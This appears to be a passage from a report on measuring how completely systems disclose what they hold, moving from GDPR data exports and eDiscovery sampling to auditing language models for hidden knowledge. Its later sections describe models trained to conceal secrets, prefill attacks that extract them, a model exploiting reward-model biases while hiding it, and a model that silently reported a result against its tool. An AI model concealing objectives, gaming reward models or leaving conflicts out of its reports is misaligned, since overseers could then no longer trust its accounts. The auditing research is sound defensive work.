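Scoring free text also requires judgement. If the record lists a journalist as covering the courts in Leeds and the model writes that she "covers legal affairs", one rater may count the fact as disclosed and another may not. Two people should score the answer separately and report how often they agree. Suppose both mark the same 24 of 50 items as disclosed and the same 20 as missing. Of the other six, each rater marks three as disclosed that the other marks as missing. They agree on 44 items, or 88 per cent.

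Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each rater marked 54 per cent of the items as disclosed, so two people marking at random at that rate would agree 0.54² + 0.46² = 50 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The evaluator can also report recall as a range, from 24 of 50 if she counts only items both raters accepted to 30 of 50 if she counts items at least one accepted. The record fixes the number of items for recall in advance. Precision is less stable because the raters must first divide the answer into items, and they might count "She lives in Leeds with two children" as one item or two.

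Every percentage should have its denominator beside it. noyb writes that 53.7 per cent of "replies" were incomplete, but the figure fits only if the denominator is all 121 requests. Of the roughly 85 requests that got a reply, about 76 per cent got an incomplete one. Urban and colleagues give the share for the same 21 companies as 55 per cent in one place and 54 per cent in another, but their table of results lists 36 companies, which makes it 58 per cent.

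A model's score also depends on how the evaluator counts repeated runs. When Jarin and colleagues counted an attribute as found if any of three answers contained it, ChatGPT's score in their memory tests roughly doubled. The lower score describes what a user can expect from asking once, and the higher one is closer to what the system holds.

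## Estimating what is missing when there is no full record

An evaluator can calculate recall only for the items in her record, and the record rarely covers everything the system holds, so she has to estimate the rest. A good start is to compare two disclosures from the same system. If the system held an item throughout but included it in only one disclosure, the other is incomplete.

### Comparing disclosures

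*Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025) compares exports from seven large online services in November 2018 and November 2023. The accounts had been open for years, so there was plenty of old data to find. Amazon's 2023 export had 44 new files with data from 2018 or earlier, including digital orders from 2012 and a Prime Video viewing history from 2014. Apple's had new folders with data from as far back as 2011. Pöhn and Gruschka conclude that both companies had left data out of their 2018 exports.

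The dates make this convincing, since Amazon is very unlikely to have started recording in 2023 what someone watched in 2014. A new file name would be weaker evidence, because Google and Facebook renamed files between the two exports.

But the comparison reveals an omission only if the company later corrects it. A file that Amazon left out both times would go undetected. Pöhn and Gruschka could not prove that any company had supplied everything, so they did not rate any of the exports as complete. They were sure only that Microsoft's was incomplete, because it lacked even the registration data. The later export is not always the fuller one, as YouTube's vanishing entries showed, so an evaluator should check each export for entries missing from the other.

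Many services have a privacy dashboard, a set of account pages where users can see and change their data. Tolsdorf, Fischer and Lo Iacono (2021), in *A case study on the implementation of the right of access*, compared the dashboards of ten services with their data exports. For each service, they listed the categories of data that appeared in its privacy statement or in their own log. The dashboards contained 53 per cent of these categories on average, and the standard exports 67 per cent. For six services, the dashboard and export together contained more than either did alone. Yahoo's export, for example, lacked contact data that its dashboard displayed.

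Spotify's first export contained 11 of 21 categories, with no sign of the other ten. An extended export, which took 16 days to arrive, contained all 21. None of the other nine services supplied a complete copy.

### Planted items

Comparisons like these prove that something is missing from one disclosure, but they don't show how much is missing from both. Planted items give a first estimate. Suppose an evaluator plants 40 facts, confirms that the system has stored them all, and finds 31 in its reply. Recall for the planted facts is 31/40, or 77.5 per cent. If the system treats them like everything else it holds, its overall recall should be about the same. If the reply also contains 90 true items that she did not plant, the system probably holds about 116 such items (90/0.775) and has left out about 26.

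But forty facts are a small sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 such tests, runs from 62 to 88 per cent, so about 13 to 54 items could be missing. This interval and the other two-sided intervals below use Wilson's formula. To narrow the interval to five percentage points either way, she would need to plant about 270 facts.

Lawyers have the same difficulty in American lawsuits, where each side has to search its own files for relevant documents and hand them over, and the other side can't see what was left behind. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) re-examined a test of this kind of search on 45,004 documents. An expert had read a random sample of 1,000 and judged 73 of them relevant. An established process, in which software selected documents for junior reviewers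 to read, had found 64.4 per cent of the 73, with a confidence interval from 52.3 to 75.3 per cent. The interval is wide because the percentage is based on only the 73 relevant documents, not all 1,000 in the sample.

The estimate also depended on who judged relevance. The junior reviewers had rejected 34 per cent of the documents that the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61 per cent of those that the junior reviewers accepted. A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for disagreement between reviewers.

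The estimate can also be wrong if the planted facts are unlike the rest of what the system holds. Planted facts are usually recent, clearly worded and supplied by the user, so a system may disclose them more readily than an old record or an inference. The mix of subjects matters too. Suppose 30 of the 40 planted facts are about everyday matters and 10 are sensitive facts about health and debts, and the reply contains 29 of the everyday facts but only two of the sensitive ones. Recall for the planted facts is about 78 per cent, but if half of everything the system holds is sensitive, its overall recall is about (97 + 20)/2 = 58 per cent. The evaluator should plant several facts of each kind that matters and report recall for each kind separately.

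*Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (2022) warns that lawyers could hide a weak search behind an overall score in the same way. Its running example is a patent case in which Qualcomm denied having participated in a standards body. The trial revealed that the company had not handed over 21 emails linking it to the body, and later searches found thousands more relevant documents. But if Qualcomm had handed over 10,000 relevant documents and left out only those 21 emails, its recall would have been 99.8 per cent.

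### Asking twice and counting the overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. This is the capture-recapture method, and an evaluator can apply it to two answers. Suppose a system names 60 items the first time and 50 the second, with 40 in common. The first answer contained 40 of the 50 items in the second, or 80 per cent. If it also contained 80 per cent of everything, there are 60/0.8 = 75 items in total. The general formula is

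*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two answers and *m* is the number of items they share. The two answers contain 70 different items between them, so about five are still missing.

The evaluator should ask the second time in a new conversation. If she asks "anything else?" in the same one, the model will probably avoid repeating itself, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. She also has to remove false items before calculating the estimate. If each answer included five more items that the model had invented, with no overlap between them, the estimate would rise to 65 × 55/40 ≈ 89 even though the model held no more information.

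Consistent omissions are a more serious problem. If the system has another 30 items that it withholds every time, the two answers and the estimate of 75 stay the same, but the true total is 105. The evaluator would believe she had seen 93 per cent of the items when she had seen only 67 per cent.

Tolsdorf and colleagues published counts that can be used to test the method on real services, though they did not run this test themselves. For each service, the table compares the number of categories on the reference list with the estimate obtained by treating the dashboard and the export as two answers.

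| Service | Dashboard | Export | In both | Estimated total | Reference list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | 8 | 8 | 6 | 11 | 19 |
| Google | 22 | 22 | 21 | 23 | 27 |
| LinkedIn | 16 | 19 | 14 | 22 | 27 |
| Yahoo | 19 | 19 | 15 | 24 | 27 |

All four estimates are too low. Four categories on the list were in neither Google's dashboard nor its export, but the estimate for Google is that hardly anything is missing, because the two overlap almost completely. The likely reason for the low estimates is that companies leave the same things out of their dashboards and exports. Technical data, such as cookie IDs, made up an average of 96 per cent of what the dashboards lacked, and was also missing from nearly all the exports. The real gaps may be somewhat smaller than the table shows, because a privacy statement can mention data that the company does not hold on a particular user.

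### Many askings of a language model

An evaluator who asks many times can account for items that rarely come up. Chao's estimator, another method from ecology, uses the number of items that appeared exactly once (*f*₁) and exactly twice (*f*₂). Its minimum estimate of the number of unseen items is about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). If 12 items appeared once and six appeared twice, at least 12 more are probably missing. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) used it to decide when people searching a document collection could stop. In simulations, a cautious version based on the confidence interval reached about the same recall as earlier methods and saved more work.

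Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a related estimator to nine language models. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematics databases, and merged different names for the same theorem. Then they counted how many theorems appeared once, twice, and so on.

To see why these counts are useful, suppose a theorem appears λ times on average in a round of queries, and its appearances follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events. The probability that it is absent from this round but appears in a second round of the same length is

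e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λ)) = e^(−λ) × (λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …)

The terms on the right are the probabilities that the theorem appears exactly once, twice and three times in a round, with alternating signs. Adding them over all theorems gives the expected number of new theorems in the second round, *n*₁ − *n*₂ + *n*₃ − …, where *n*ₛ is the number of theorems that appeared exactly *s* times in the first. If the second round is much longer, the terms become very large, so Li and colleagues used a smoothed version that gives less weight to later terms.

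ChatGPT-4o named 702 theorems, and the method predicted a total of 1,189 if the researchers made 100 times as many further queries. The older ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems, 868, but had a lower predicted total of 1,064. The researchers also set aside part of the answers and accurately predicted what was in them, but this tested predictions for at most three times as many further queries, not 100 times.

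Some of the longer predictions contradict each other. For one Mistral model, the method estimated 1,723 diseases that affect particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds.

Changing the prompt to give clearer instructions and ask for 20 theorems instead of 10 raised both the number of theorems named and the estimated total. The model's weights hadn't changed, so the estimate can't measure everything in them. It predicts how many theorems one particular prompt would eventually get the model to name, and theorems the model never names in response to that prompt don't affect it.

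### Sampling what the disclosure left out

If someone can list the items a system might have left out, checking a random sample of them is more reliable than asking the system again. Suppose an agent's logs contain 10,000 entries that its report did not mention. An auditor reads 300 of them at random and finds six that should have been included. That rate of 2 per cent suggests that about 200 of the 10,000 entries belonged in the report. If the report disclosed 200 items, it left out about half of what it should have contained.

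Lawyers call this an elusion test. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. The test is useful because searchers can miss a great deal without noticing. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) recounts an early evaluation in which Blair and Maron found that lawyers and paralegals had retrieved only about 20 per cent of the relevant documents.

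Such a test gives a quite uncertain result when it finds few hits. With six hits in 300, the confidence interval runs from about 92 to 429 missing items, so the report's recall could be anywhere from 32 to 68 per cent. A low elusion rate can also seem reassuring when much is missing, as it did in a patent dispute between the companies Deal Genius and O2COOL.

In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (2023), Deal Genius handed over 54 emails after repeating a search. It then sampled 2,397 of the documents it had not handed over and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08 per cent. In his order, the court-appointed special master, Philip Favro, applied this rate to all 662,502 remaining documents and estimated that about 530 relevant ones were still among them. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 150 to 2,000.

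O2COOL then proposed another keyword search, which found 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro thought this cast doubt on the elusion test and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search. But the sample contained only about one in 250 of the documents, so even a perfectly drawn sample would have missed all 28 about nine times in ten. Random sampling can estimate how many documents are missing, but a targeted search is a better way to find them.

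Favro also pointed out that Deal Genius had included potentially hundreds of thousands of emails from outside the relevant period. Such padding lowers the elusion rate without reducing the number of missing documents. It also makes hits rarer, so a sample of the same size gives a less precise estimate. An evaluator should therefore remove obviously irrelevant candidates before drawing the sample, and report the estimated number of missing items as well as the rate.

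Deal Genius had a reason for sampling 2,399 documents. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), that many are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, which led to an "odd fixation" on the number among lawyers. But two per cent of 662,502 documents is about 13,000, so this margin may be useless for estimating recall. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of grossly exaggerating how accurately sampling can measure recall.

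A better test also checks the documents that the search accepted and those that a person read and rejected. The federal district court for the Northern District of Illinois set out such a test in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). Where software had helped with the search, an expert would read 500 documents that the search had identified as relevant, 500 that a reviewer had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded before anyone read them. The expert would see all 3,000 in one set without knowing where each came from. The parties would then scale up the number of relevant documents from each source to estimate recall. Under the order, recall of 70 to 80 per cent is consistent with an adequate review, but the parties also have to look at what kinds of documents the search missed.

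However, the order assumes that the collection is complete and defines it as whatever remains after keyword searches and other filters. A relevant email that a keyword search removed can't appear in the sample, so it doesn't reduce the estimated recall. An evaluator of an AI agent would have the same problem if she sampled the tool log but the agent had also acted through a program that didn't write to the log.

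A model's weights contain no set of documents to sample. An evaluator can write 10,000 questions on a subject and ask the model a random 300 of those its account did not cover, but she can detect an omission only if the model answers.

### What zero hits show

Suppose the auditor had found nothing in her 300 entries. The missing share could still be above zero, and a shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper limit. If a share *p* of the entries belongs in the report, the probability of finding none in *n* random draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent:

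(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 draws, the limit is 1 per cent, or 100 missing items among 10,000. A report that disclosed 200 items might therefore have a recall of only 67 per cent even though the auditor found nothing wrong. By this rule, she would need about 3,000 draws to lower the limit to 10 missing items.

The same rule applies if a system discloses every planted item. For 14 out of 14, the rule gives a minimum recall of 1 − 3/14 = 79 per cent, close to the exact figure of 80.7 per cent that Lewis and colleagues calculate. Their table also shows that, to be 95 per cent confident that recall is at least 80 per cent, an evaluator needs 14 out of 14, 28 out of 30 or 45 out of 50. With only 14 planted items, a single grading mistake could change the verdict.

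She must also decide in advance how many tests to run. Some reviewers search until they think they have finished, then sample the remainder. If the sample contains anything relevant, they search further and sample again, stopping at the first sample that contains nothing relevant. Lewis and colleagues criticise this because every repeat is another chance for a sample to miss the relevant items by luck. If 1 per cent of the remainder is relevant, a sample of 100 will miss all of it about 37 per cent of the time. Even if the extra searching between tests achieved nothing, the chance that at least one of five such samples contained nothing relevant would be 90 per cent.

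### Systems that omit the same things every time

If an export tool or a model's training causes the same omission every time, repeating the request can mislead, because the confidence interval narrows around 75 items when the true number is 105. In the extreme case of form letters like Schiphol's, the two lists are identical, so the capture-recapture estimate of missing items is zero.

A party that knows how the evaluator works can also defeat these methods on purpose. It can disclose anything that looks planted, pad the set of documents an auditor samples from, or remove embarrassing records before anyone defines the collection. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* describes intentional manipulation of search software as nearly impossible to distinguish from a mistake.

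An evaluator can make it harder for a model to keep omitting the same items by varying how she asks. She can reword the question, ask in another language, start new sessions, or set a task that would draw on the information, such as writing a news story. Suppose 12 of the 30 withheld items appear when she asks in French, and another eight appear when she sets a writing task. She now knows her estimate of 75 was too low. But the model withholds the last 10 items in every setting she has tried, so they still have no effect on her estimates. She can observe only that new variations have stopped producing new items, which would also happen if there were none left.

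Varying the question probably works best when an omission depends on superficial features of the wording, for instance because the training that caused it used only English examples. It probably works less well on a model that recognises the subject in any language. Ten rewordings may all set off the same refusal, so she shouldn't count them as ten independent tests. She should compare the results for each kind of variation before combining them. If the French answers regularly include debts and the English ones never do, the difference is probably not due to chance.

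A list made without the system's involvement is more useful than another answer from the system. Suppose the evaluator has an independent record of 20 items, and 14 of them are among the 70 that the system disclosed in its first two answers. Capture-recapture now gives 70 × 20/14 = 100, much closer to the true total of 105. This works only if the system is about as likely to withhold the items in her record as other items. If her record is a log of her own actions and the system withholds only what it inferred about her, all 20 items could be among the 70, and the estimate would fall to 70.

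## Finding knowledge a language model holds but does not state

Rewording a question may never bring out the last ten withheld items, because the model still generates the start of its answer. An evaluator with more control over the model can instead write the start of the answer and let the model continue, or read the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Researchers have tried both methods on test models.

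### Three kinds of secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information but deny or conceal it when asked.

- The first family has a secret word, such as "gold". The model gives hints about the word in a guessing game but never says it. It learned the word from 300 conversations that hinted at it without containing it.
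- The second receives an instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. If the encoded text tells it to reply as a telegram, it does so, but it won't reveal the instruction.
- The third has learned the user's gender from 500 examples of answers that suited a woman or a man. Asked how much iron the user needs, the model for women gives the figure for women. Asked for the user's gender, it says it cannot tell.

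The researchers checked that each model used its secret, to rule out the first of the five causes of omission, which is that the system lacks the item. They asked the first family to hint at a word of its choice, gave the second family encoded instructions that were not in its training data, and asked the third family 400 two-option questions whose answers depended on the user's gender. The trained models did about as well as untrained models that had the secret in their prompt, while untrained models without it scored at or near chance.

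A second, smaller model then acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret. The researchers made it smaller because people who check the most advanced models will probably have to rely on weaker ones. They told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. It got one guess at the word and five at the instruction, and it chose between two options for the gender. For the encoded instruction, the researchers picked an auditor that could not decode Base64, because otherwise it could have read the answer in the prompt.

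### Prefilled answers, layers and features

A chat model generates its reply piece by piece, each continuing the text so far. In a prefill attack, the evaluator writes the opening words of the reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. A refusal usually starts in the first few words, which the evaluator has already supplied. In a variant, the evaluator begins the user's next message with "Yes, it's:" and the model completes it. Training a model to keep a secret may affect only what it writes as the assistant, so it may still reveal the secret when writing as the user. Both methods are black-box, but they need software that lets the evaluator start a message for the model to finish, which many public chatbots do not offer.

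The white-box methods use activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. A model's final step normally turns only the last layer's activations into a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer, and may show a word that later layers suppress. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) used it on a model that wrote its reasoning in a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. In the middle layers, the lens still showed plain English words, from which the researchers could reconstruct most of the reasoning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer lens that more reliably shows the intermediate steps a model uses, though they present the work as preliminary.

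A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. If a feature for women's health is active while the model says it can't tell the user's gender, the auditor has a clue. Many features are active on almost any text, so Cywiński and colleagues ranked them by

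score = average activation × log(1 / share of ordinary text on which the feature is active)

and gave the auditor the top ones. They also tried adding random noise to the activations, which might disrupt the concealment and which other researchers have used to test for hidden abilities.

### Results on the test models

The table gives the auditor's scores when the model had been asked directly for its secret. For the word and the gender, the score is the percentage of correct guesses. For the instruction, the score is a rating out of 100 of how closely the best of the five guesses matched it.

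| What the auditor received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer only | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Prefilled answer | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| Prefilled user message | 7 | 97 | 98 |
| Logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Words closest to the activations | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Descriptions of features | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Answers generated with added noise | 1 | 17 | 57 |

Prefilling worked almost every time on the instruction and the gender but rarely on the word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute the failures on the word to training that strongly suppressed one particular English word. Prefilling succeeded notably more often when they also asked for the word in another language. An evaluator who suspects that training has blocked a specific term should therefore also ask for translations, synonyms and descriptions.

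The white-box methods helped less, and none was best in every case. Feature descriptions were the most useful for gender but almost useless for the word. Noise helped only a little, partly because some garbled replies happened to contain clues such as gendered emoji.

White-box methods did much better when the model was answering an ordinary request. When the secret-word model was asked for a hint, the auditor guessed the word 42 per cent of the time from its answer alone and 84 per cent of the time with the logit lens. With the same lens, the auditor succeeded only 4 per cent of the time when the model was directly told to reveal the word. The model has to use some information about gold to give a hint about it, but it can refuse in the same way whatever the word is, so the word may not be in the activations during a refusal. The evaluator should therefore apply these methods while the model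 is doing a task that needs the information, which probably matters more than which white-box method she chooses.

The researchers also took the same readings from the original models, before they were trained to hold secrets. On ordinary requests, these readings lowered the auditor's score for the word from 42 per cent to between 9 and 30 per cent, and left its score for gender at or below chance. The encoded instruction was a partial exception, because the original model could already decode some Base64. The gains from the trained models' readings therefore came from their secrets, not merely from giving the auditor more to read.

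Comparing a model with its earlier version can also reveal a secret. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sorted the activations of 21 secret-word models into regions and kept those that contained no activations from the original model. For 17 of the 21, at least one of these regions had the secret word among its four closest vocabulary entries, and for 12 it was the closest. The activations came from hint games, when the models were using their secret words. An auditor who did not know the word would still have to work out which region indicated it, and would need a copy of the model from before it learned the secret.

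### Facts that ordinary models do not produce

Nobody trained the models in the next study to hide anything. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether language models encode more facts than they express, and first needed a measure of knowledge that works for both. They take a question, collect plausible answers, and pair each correct answer with each wrong one. A scoring method then gives every answer a number, and the model's knowledge *K* is

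*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

An external scoring method uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to words. An internal method may also use the model's activations. Under the paper's definition, the model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external method.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, which misled the model, and it was 76 per cent likely to generate "BMW". The two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were each paired with four wrong ones, and *K* was the share of these eight pairs in which the correct answer ranked higher. When the answers were scored by probability, "Volvo" ranked above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so *K* was 3/8. The internal method ranked both correct answers above all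 four wrong ones, so *K* was 8/8.

The internal method was a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether an answer is right. The researchers trained it on separate questions so that it could not learn the test answers. The test used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and the researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe gave a higher *K* than any external method for every model and type of question. The average difference was 40 per cent, but it was 57 per cent for Gemma and only 14 per cent for Llama.

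For about 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. The estimates based on repeated asking would miss these facts too.

The best external method was to show the model a candidate answer and measure how likely it was to call that answer true. In Llama, this revealed much of what the model had not produced unaided. After asking an open question, an evaluator can therefore present specific answers one at a time, with false ones mixed in, and ask the model whether each is true.

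However, she can only do this for answers that she already has. The probe has the same limit, since it ranks candidate answers but cannot produce them. A high rank also shows only that the information is encoded, which is the weakest of the three senses of "know". Finally, the definition compares the probe with all possible external methods, but the researchers tried only three, so a better way of questioning the models might narrow the gap.

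A similar approach can help distinguish a model that is withholding an answer from one that doesn't know it. Dye objected to treating silence as bad news because an outsider who sees only silence cannot tell the two apart. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) instructed eight models to conceal answers and looked in their activations for signs that they recognised the correct option. This method recovered the concealed answers with scores of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for questions whose answers the models did not know.

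A probe of a model's internal state can score well by detecting the answer the model is about to give rather than what it recognises. One probe that did this scored 0.985, but fell to chance in a test that separated the two. The study's main method passed that test. On a model that hid its abilities unless the prompt contained a password, the internal reading distinguished concealed items from unknown ones with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Black-box features scored 0.85. Combining the two raised the score to 0.93, so an evaluator with both kinds of access should use both.

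### The problem with training on human judgements

Researchers know the answers to questions about car makers, so they can use those questions to train a probe. Training one is harder for questions that people cannot answer, such as whether an agent has hidden a change so well that nobody can find it. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues described this difficulty as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

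Suppose an AI model manages a company's backups. The developers train a second network, the reporter, to read the first model's activations and say whether the latest backup is intact. Human judges supply the training answers by looking at a dashboard. Two very different reporters could do well in this training:

- One reads from the activations whether the backup is intact.
- The other predicts what a judge who saw the dashboard would conclude.

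If the dashboard is right in every training case, both reporters get every answer right and receive the same score. If the judges were wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, the truthful reporter would be marked wrong in those 20 and score 98 per cent. The reporter that predicts the judges' answers would score 100 per cent, so training would favour it. If something later corrupted the backup while the dashboard still showed green, that reporter would report that the backup was fine.

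More human answers of the same kind don't help, because both reporters fit them. Developers can look for cases where they know the truth and a judge would not, as researchers do with planted secrets, but they can't be sure that the reporter behaves the same way on secrets that nobody planted.

Activation oracles are roughly this kind of reporter. They are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, using cases where researchers already know the answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used secret-word models to study how fine-tuning can give oracles blind spots for particular concepts. An evaluator who got no answer from such an oracle could easily attribute the failure to the model under test instead of the oracle.

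### Translating activations into sentences

A newer tool takes its training signal from the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second is trained to reconstruct the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training reduces the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² between the activation *h* and its reconstruction *ĥ*. The text therefore has to carry information about the activation, and no human needs to say what the activation means. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

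This removes human judges from the main training but not all outside influence, because the two copies first learn from summaries that another model wrote after reading only the text. Some early versions that skipped this step produced garbled paragraphs even as the reconstructions improved. The tool therefore starts out describing what a reader of the text would notice, while the evaluator wants to find what that reader would miss.

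The tool has found omissions in the reports of commercial models. In one test, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Translations of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and they mentioned deception only when it wrote the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone. A second method, which traces how internal features affect an output, supported the finding that the model registered the discrepancy.

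The translations also contain many false statements, such as quotations from documents that the model never received. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across several neighbouring words. They could check claims about the input text, but not claims about what the model believed. An evaluator should treat a translation as a lead and confirm it by changing the prompt, searching the training data or using another method.

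Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested these autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text, on knowledge that a small model, Qwen3-8B, had picked up without any special training. They gave the model blog posts, extracts from old books and English essays, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. With nearly all of the 32 question wordings they tried, the model answered more accurately from translations of its own activations than from the original text. Clues to age or native language help a model predict the next word, but Qwen3-8B's training as an assistant probably did not teach it to report them. Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so the same test would find little hidden knowledge in stronger models.

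They also reduced the number of false claims by adding a final stage of training, in which another model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the translations became vague. The reward also means that training again relies on a judge, which can reward only what it can verify. This might discourage exactly the claims about hidden knowledge that nobody can check, although the other test scores did not drop much, except for detecting artificially inserted concepts.

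Anthropic's interpretability team has since made such tools a priority. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output is less useful for catching misbehaviour. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitors for misbehaviour that a model does not mention. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but in December 2026 the team did not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

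### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

An evaluator may have to discover a whole pattern of behaviour and its cause, rather than a single secret word. In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a test model for an exercise in which auditors had to work out what was wrong with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score outputs during training. According to the study, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the Haiku model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

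Earlier audits of this model depended on access to its training data. Automated auditors could succeed with a sparse autoencoder, for instance, only if researchers had trained the autoencoder on the same invented documents as the model. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent a tool for translating the model's activations into words, which they had trained only on general text. The agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting the errors of reward models, and it could do so without searching any training data. Typically, it noticed an oddity, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe, translated the activations, and found them described as "known reward model biases".

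The tool was itself a further-trained copy of the test model, so its weights already contained the invented study. Some of its output may have come from those weights rather than from the activation it was reading. This hardly matters to an evaluator who wants to know what the weights contain, but it makes the output weaker evidence of what the test model was using at that moment.

The tool also did not noticeably increase the number of individual biases the agent found. It helped explain oddities the agent had already seen. An audit can therefore find the cause of a model's behaviour and count as a success even though its list of the 47 behaviours is far from complete.

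Searching the documents was also very effective. When the agent could search only the original training text, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the translation tool did not improve its results. The agent did worse when it could also search the data from later training, because it spent most of its time on that data. An evaluator with access to the training data should search all of it before examining the activations.

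*AuditBench* (2026) extends this kind of exercise to 56 models with hidden behaviours. Its automated auditor did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to write varied prompts. White-box tools sometimes helped, but several tools that did well when tested alone did not improve the auditor's results. Testing a tool alone doesn't measure how well an agent decides when to use it and whether to trust its output.

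### Clues and planted secrets

In these experiments the auditors usually had a clue that a real evaluator would lack when asking, for example, what else a model knows about a journalist. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor whether the secret was a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender, because it could hardly have worked this out from a single conversation. An auditor choosing between two genders would be right half the time by guessing. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), a study of another tool for reading activations, instructs its auditor to look for a single hidden word.

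Some of the methods also depend on the evaluator having a clue. An evaluator who prefills "My secret is:" must already suspect that there is a secret, and an auditor with 200 feature descriptions will notice the one about women's health sooner if she is looking for a gender. The scores above 90 per cent are therefore evidence that prefilling can confirm a suspicion, but much weaker evidence of how often it would lead an evaluator to suspect a secret in the first place.

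The auditors of the hidden-objective model had a weaker clue, knowing only that something was wrong with the model. Researchers have also found a few problems without being told of any. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The translated activations showed that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied, and even before the message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. The researchers still had visibly odd behavior to start from, and the published cases do not show how many searches found nothing.

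Planted secrets may also be easier to find than natural ones. In an earlier version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models only on data related to the secret. This left traces throughout the activations and made the white-box methods unrealistically successful on the secret word. They then mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, which lowered the scores to those in the table. They warn that a secret that emerges over several stages of training may be spread more widely through the model and harder to read.

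How a behaviour is planted also affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, behaviours that models had learned from invented documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and more thorough training against confession made behaviours harder to find. The second result suggests that some planted secrets are harder to find than natural ones. Nobody has trained an ordinary model to deny that it can tell a writer's native language, so a better question may be enough to get the answer. It is unknown which effect is larger, and this probably differs from one kind of knowledge to another.

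### Hits and misses

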